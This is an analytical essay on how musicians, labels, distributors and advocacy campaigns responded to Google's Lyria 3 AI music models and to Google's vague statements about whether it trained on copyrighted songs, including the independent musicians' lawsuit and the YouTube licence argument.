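On 18 February 2026, the day Google launched Lyria 3, a commenter on X wrote that "mindful of copyright" sounded "worryingly like intentional misdirection". The commenter, whom MusicRadar quoted without naming, advised people to assume that Google had trained on copyrighted work without a licence unless it said otherwise.

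That rule is a way to deal with uncertainty and provides no evidence about the training data. Google's fuller answer to Billboard would not satisfy the commenter either, because it does not rule out unlicensed copying.

In March, after the independent musicians sued, Complete Music Update asked what legal basis Google would have for using their music, even if the bigger labels had given permission for theirs. It expected Google to argue fair use. Google instead relied on the YouTube licence when it moved to dismiss the case in June.

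The article also pointed out that Google might gain from a ruling that AI training is not fair use. All developers would then need licences, and Google already has contracts with the music industry, a rights management system and a large audience. A start-up would have to build all of this. But Google could also owe heavy damages for any unlicensed training it had already done, so it would not necessarily benefit overall.

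Google's licence argument drew harsher comments. In June, Complete Music Update contrasted it with YouTube's 2023 promise to embrace AI "responsibly together with our music partners". It took "music partners" to mean the labels and distributors with their own contracts, not the independent artists who upload videos themselves. It presumed that those contracts give Google much narrower rights to train on music, but cited no contract.

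The article called the argument "a really bad look" for YouTube, which has spent years building good relations with musicians. It also criticised Google for withholding information about the training data and then telling the court that the musicians had only a hypothesis. That is a fair complaint about Google's public conduct, but in court plaintiffs still have to give some reason to believe that Google copied their work, even when Google holds the best evidence.

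On 19 June, *If You Upload To YouTube You Give Consent For AI Training* (2026), a post on the music industry blog Music 3.0, accused Google of believing that it needs no permission "to steal your content". Calling this stealing assumes that Google has no valid licence to use the songs, which is the legal question.

It was some consolation, according to the blog, that Lyria "isn't that popular". Google had put Lyria 3 in products with hundreds of millions of users, according to The Batch, though many of them may never have tried it. If few people use Lyria, musicians will lose less work to it, but its popularity doesn't affect whether Google had permission to copy their songs.

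### Reactions to Lyria 3 Pro

When Google launched Lyria 3 Pro in March 2026, Music Business Worldwide wrote that the company was "carefully choosing the language" about its training. The article quoted the rights statement and mentioned Billboard's 2024 report and the AI "guardrails" in Universal's contract with YouTube, but it did not accuse Google of saying anything false. The careful wording may hide something, or it may reflect legal caution, since musicians had just sued the company.

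RouteNote, which distributes music for independent artists, covered the launch in *Google doubles down on AI music creation with Lyria 3 Pro* and wrote that questions remained about whether Google had trained the model on copyrighted material. Its paraphrase of Google's answer added the word "only", which made the assurance firmer than the one in Google's launch post. RouteNote also expected longer AI tracks to raise more questions about competition, rights and ownership.

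Believe responded much more favourably, offering its artists Flow Music, which runs on Lyria 3 Pro. In its May report on the partnership, Music Business Worldwide noted that Google's phrasing "has come under scrutiny" and cited the independent musicians' lawsuit as the example. Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, had told the publication the week before that generative AI would "democratize creativity".

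Ladegaillerie welcomed some generators more than others. Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks* reports that Believe's ban on songs from "pirate studios" covered Suno at the time. He said the technology for detecting such songs was "99% reliable".

Believe later changed its position on Suno. On 8 September, Shulman (2026) announced in *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore* that Suno and Believe would work together. Suno released its licensed v6 models the next day. The change therefore fits Believe's stated policy of accepting only licensed generators.

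TuneCore bases its AI policy on "Consent, Control, Compensation, and Transparency". Google's published statements about Lyria 3 Pro do not show that the company meets these principles for the musicians whose work it used.

### Campaigns about AI music in general

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creators' organisations, launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation" in January 2026. Hundreds of American creators signed its declaration, which demands that AI companies get licences before training on existing work, according to Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026). The signatories noted that some companies had already begun getting licences.

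RouteNote's *Hundreds of US creators back “Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign against AI firms* puts the number of creators at around 800. It lists the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the major record companies, among the backers. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, also belongs to the campaign, according to *“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026) in Allegro, the magazine of the union's New York branch.

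The magazine accuses technology companies, "including those among the richest in the world", of copying creative work without permission or payment. That description could include Google, but the campaign began several weeks before Lyria 3 came out, so it was not a response to the model or the rights statement.

In June the Human Artistry Campaign protested against Suno. It sponsored a mobile billboard in Santa Monica, where investors and technology executives were meeting, and a plane towed a banner reading "Say no to Suno". The Trichordist's *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation, Artists Took Their Message Directly* (2026) describes the protest.

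IMPALA, which represents more than 6,000 independent music companies in Europe, tells members in *AI make sure your rights are reserved* to publish declarations reserving their rights, even if the licensing agency Merlin has already done so for them. Such a declaration could help a label if Google relied on the EU's text and data mining exception, but it would not by itself cancel permission the label had given Google in a contract.

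The RIAA, IMPALA, the Human Artistry Campaign and A2IM, the American trade body for independent labels, do not appear to have issued statements on Lyria or Google's wording. Their general demands for licences would apply to Google if it trained on unlicensed music, but do not show that these groups believe it did.

Some well-known artists spoke out in June 2026, after The Atlantic released a tool for searching a dataset of more than 21 million tracks used to train AI. The singer SZA wrote that "music AI" had trained on 238 of her songs and that nothing could make this acceptable to her. She also argued that the harm fell disproportionately on Black musicians. The producer Kenny Beats accused Suno of "stealing from countless struggling musicians". Paste's *SZA, Kenny Beats speak out against their catalogs being used* (2026) quotes both.

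Neither mentions Google or Lyria in the quoted statements, and finding a song in the dataset does not show that Google used it. But the reaction suggests that few famous artists have criticised Lyria partly because they cannot check whether Google used their songs. SZA could look up hers in The Atlantic's tool, but Google has published no such list.

### Why major labels may respond differently

The major labels sued Suno and Udio in 2024 but do not appear to have sued Google over Lyria, and they have not explained the difference.

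YouTube pays the major labels to stream their music under contracts that they regularly renegotiate. If Universal wanted Google to leave its recordings out of Lyria's training, it could ask for this in the next contract and threaten to withhold its catalogue. Attacking Google in public would gain it less and might endanger the negotiations. Maya, the independent singer who uploads her own songs, has no contract to renegotiate. She can complain, take her music off YouTube or sue.

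The major labels may also know something the public does not, such as that their contracts forbid training or that Google has paid them for it. They may instead be waiting for a fair use ruling against Suno before they challenge Google, a much larger company.

Sony earns income from YouTube, but in 2024 it warned Google and other companies not to train on its music. Not all independent companies oppose Google. Believe, for example, has partnered with it.

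Even if a major label approved of Google's training, the singers and session players on its recordings might not. Paste reports that the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner in early June 2026 over their alleged licensing of music to Suno and Udio.

### Google's replies

Google has mostly answered questions about the training data by repeating its rights statement, regardless of audience. Musicians get the same information as advertising agencies, although musicians need to know about particular songs.

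On its product page, Google DeepMind says that AI should "enhance human creativity, not replace it", and that it works with artists on "guardrails that address their concerns". It does not say what those concerns are. The measures it describes are filters against harmful content, privacy and safety features, and the SynthID watermark. None of them lets musicians find out whether Google trained on their songs or refuse to let their songs be used for training.
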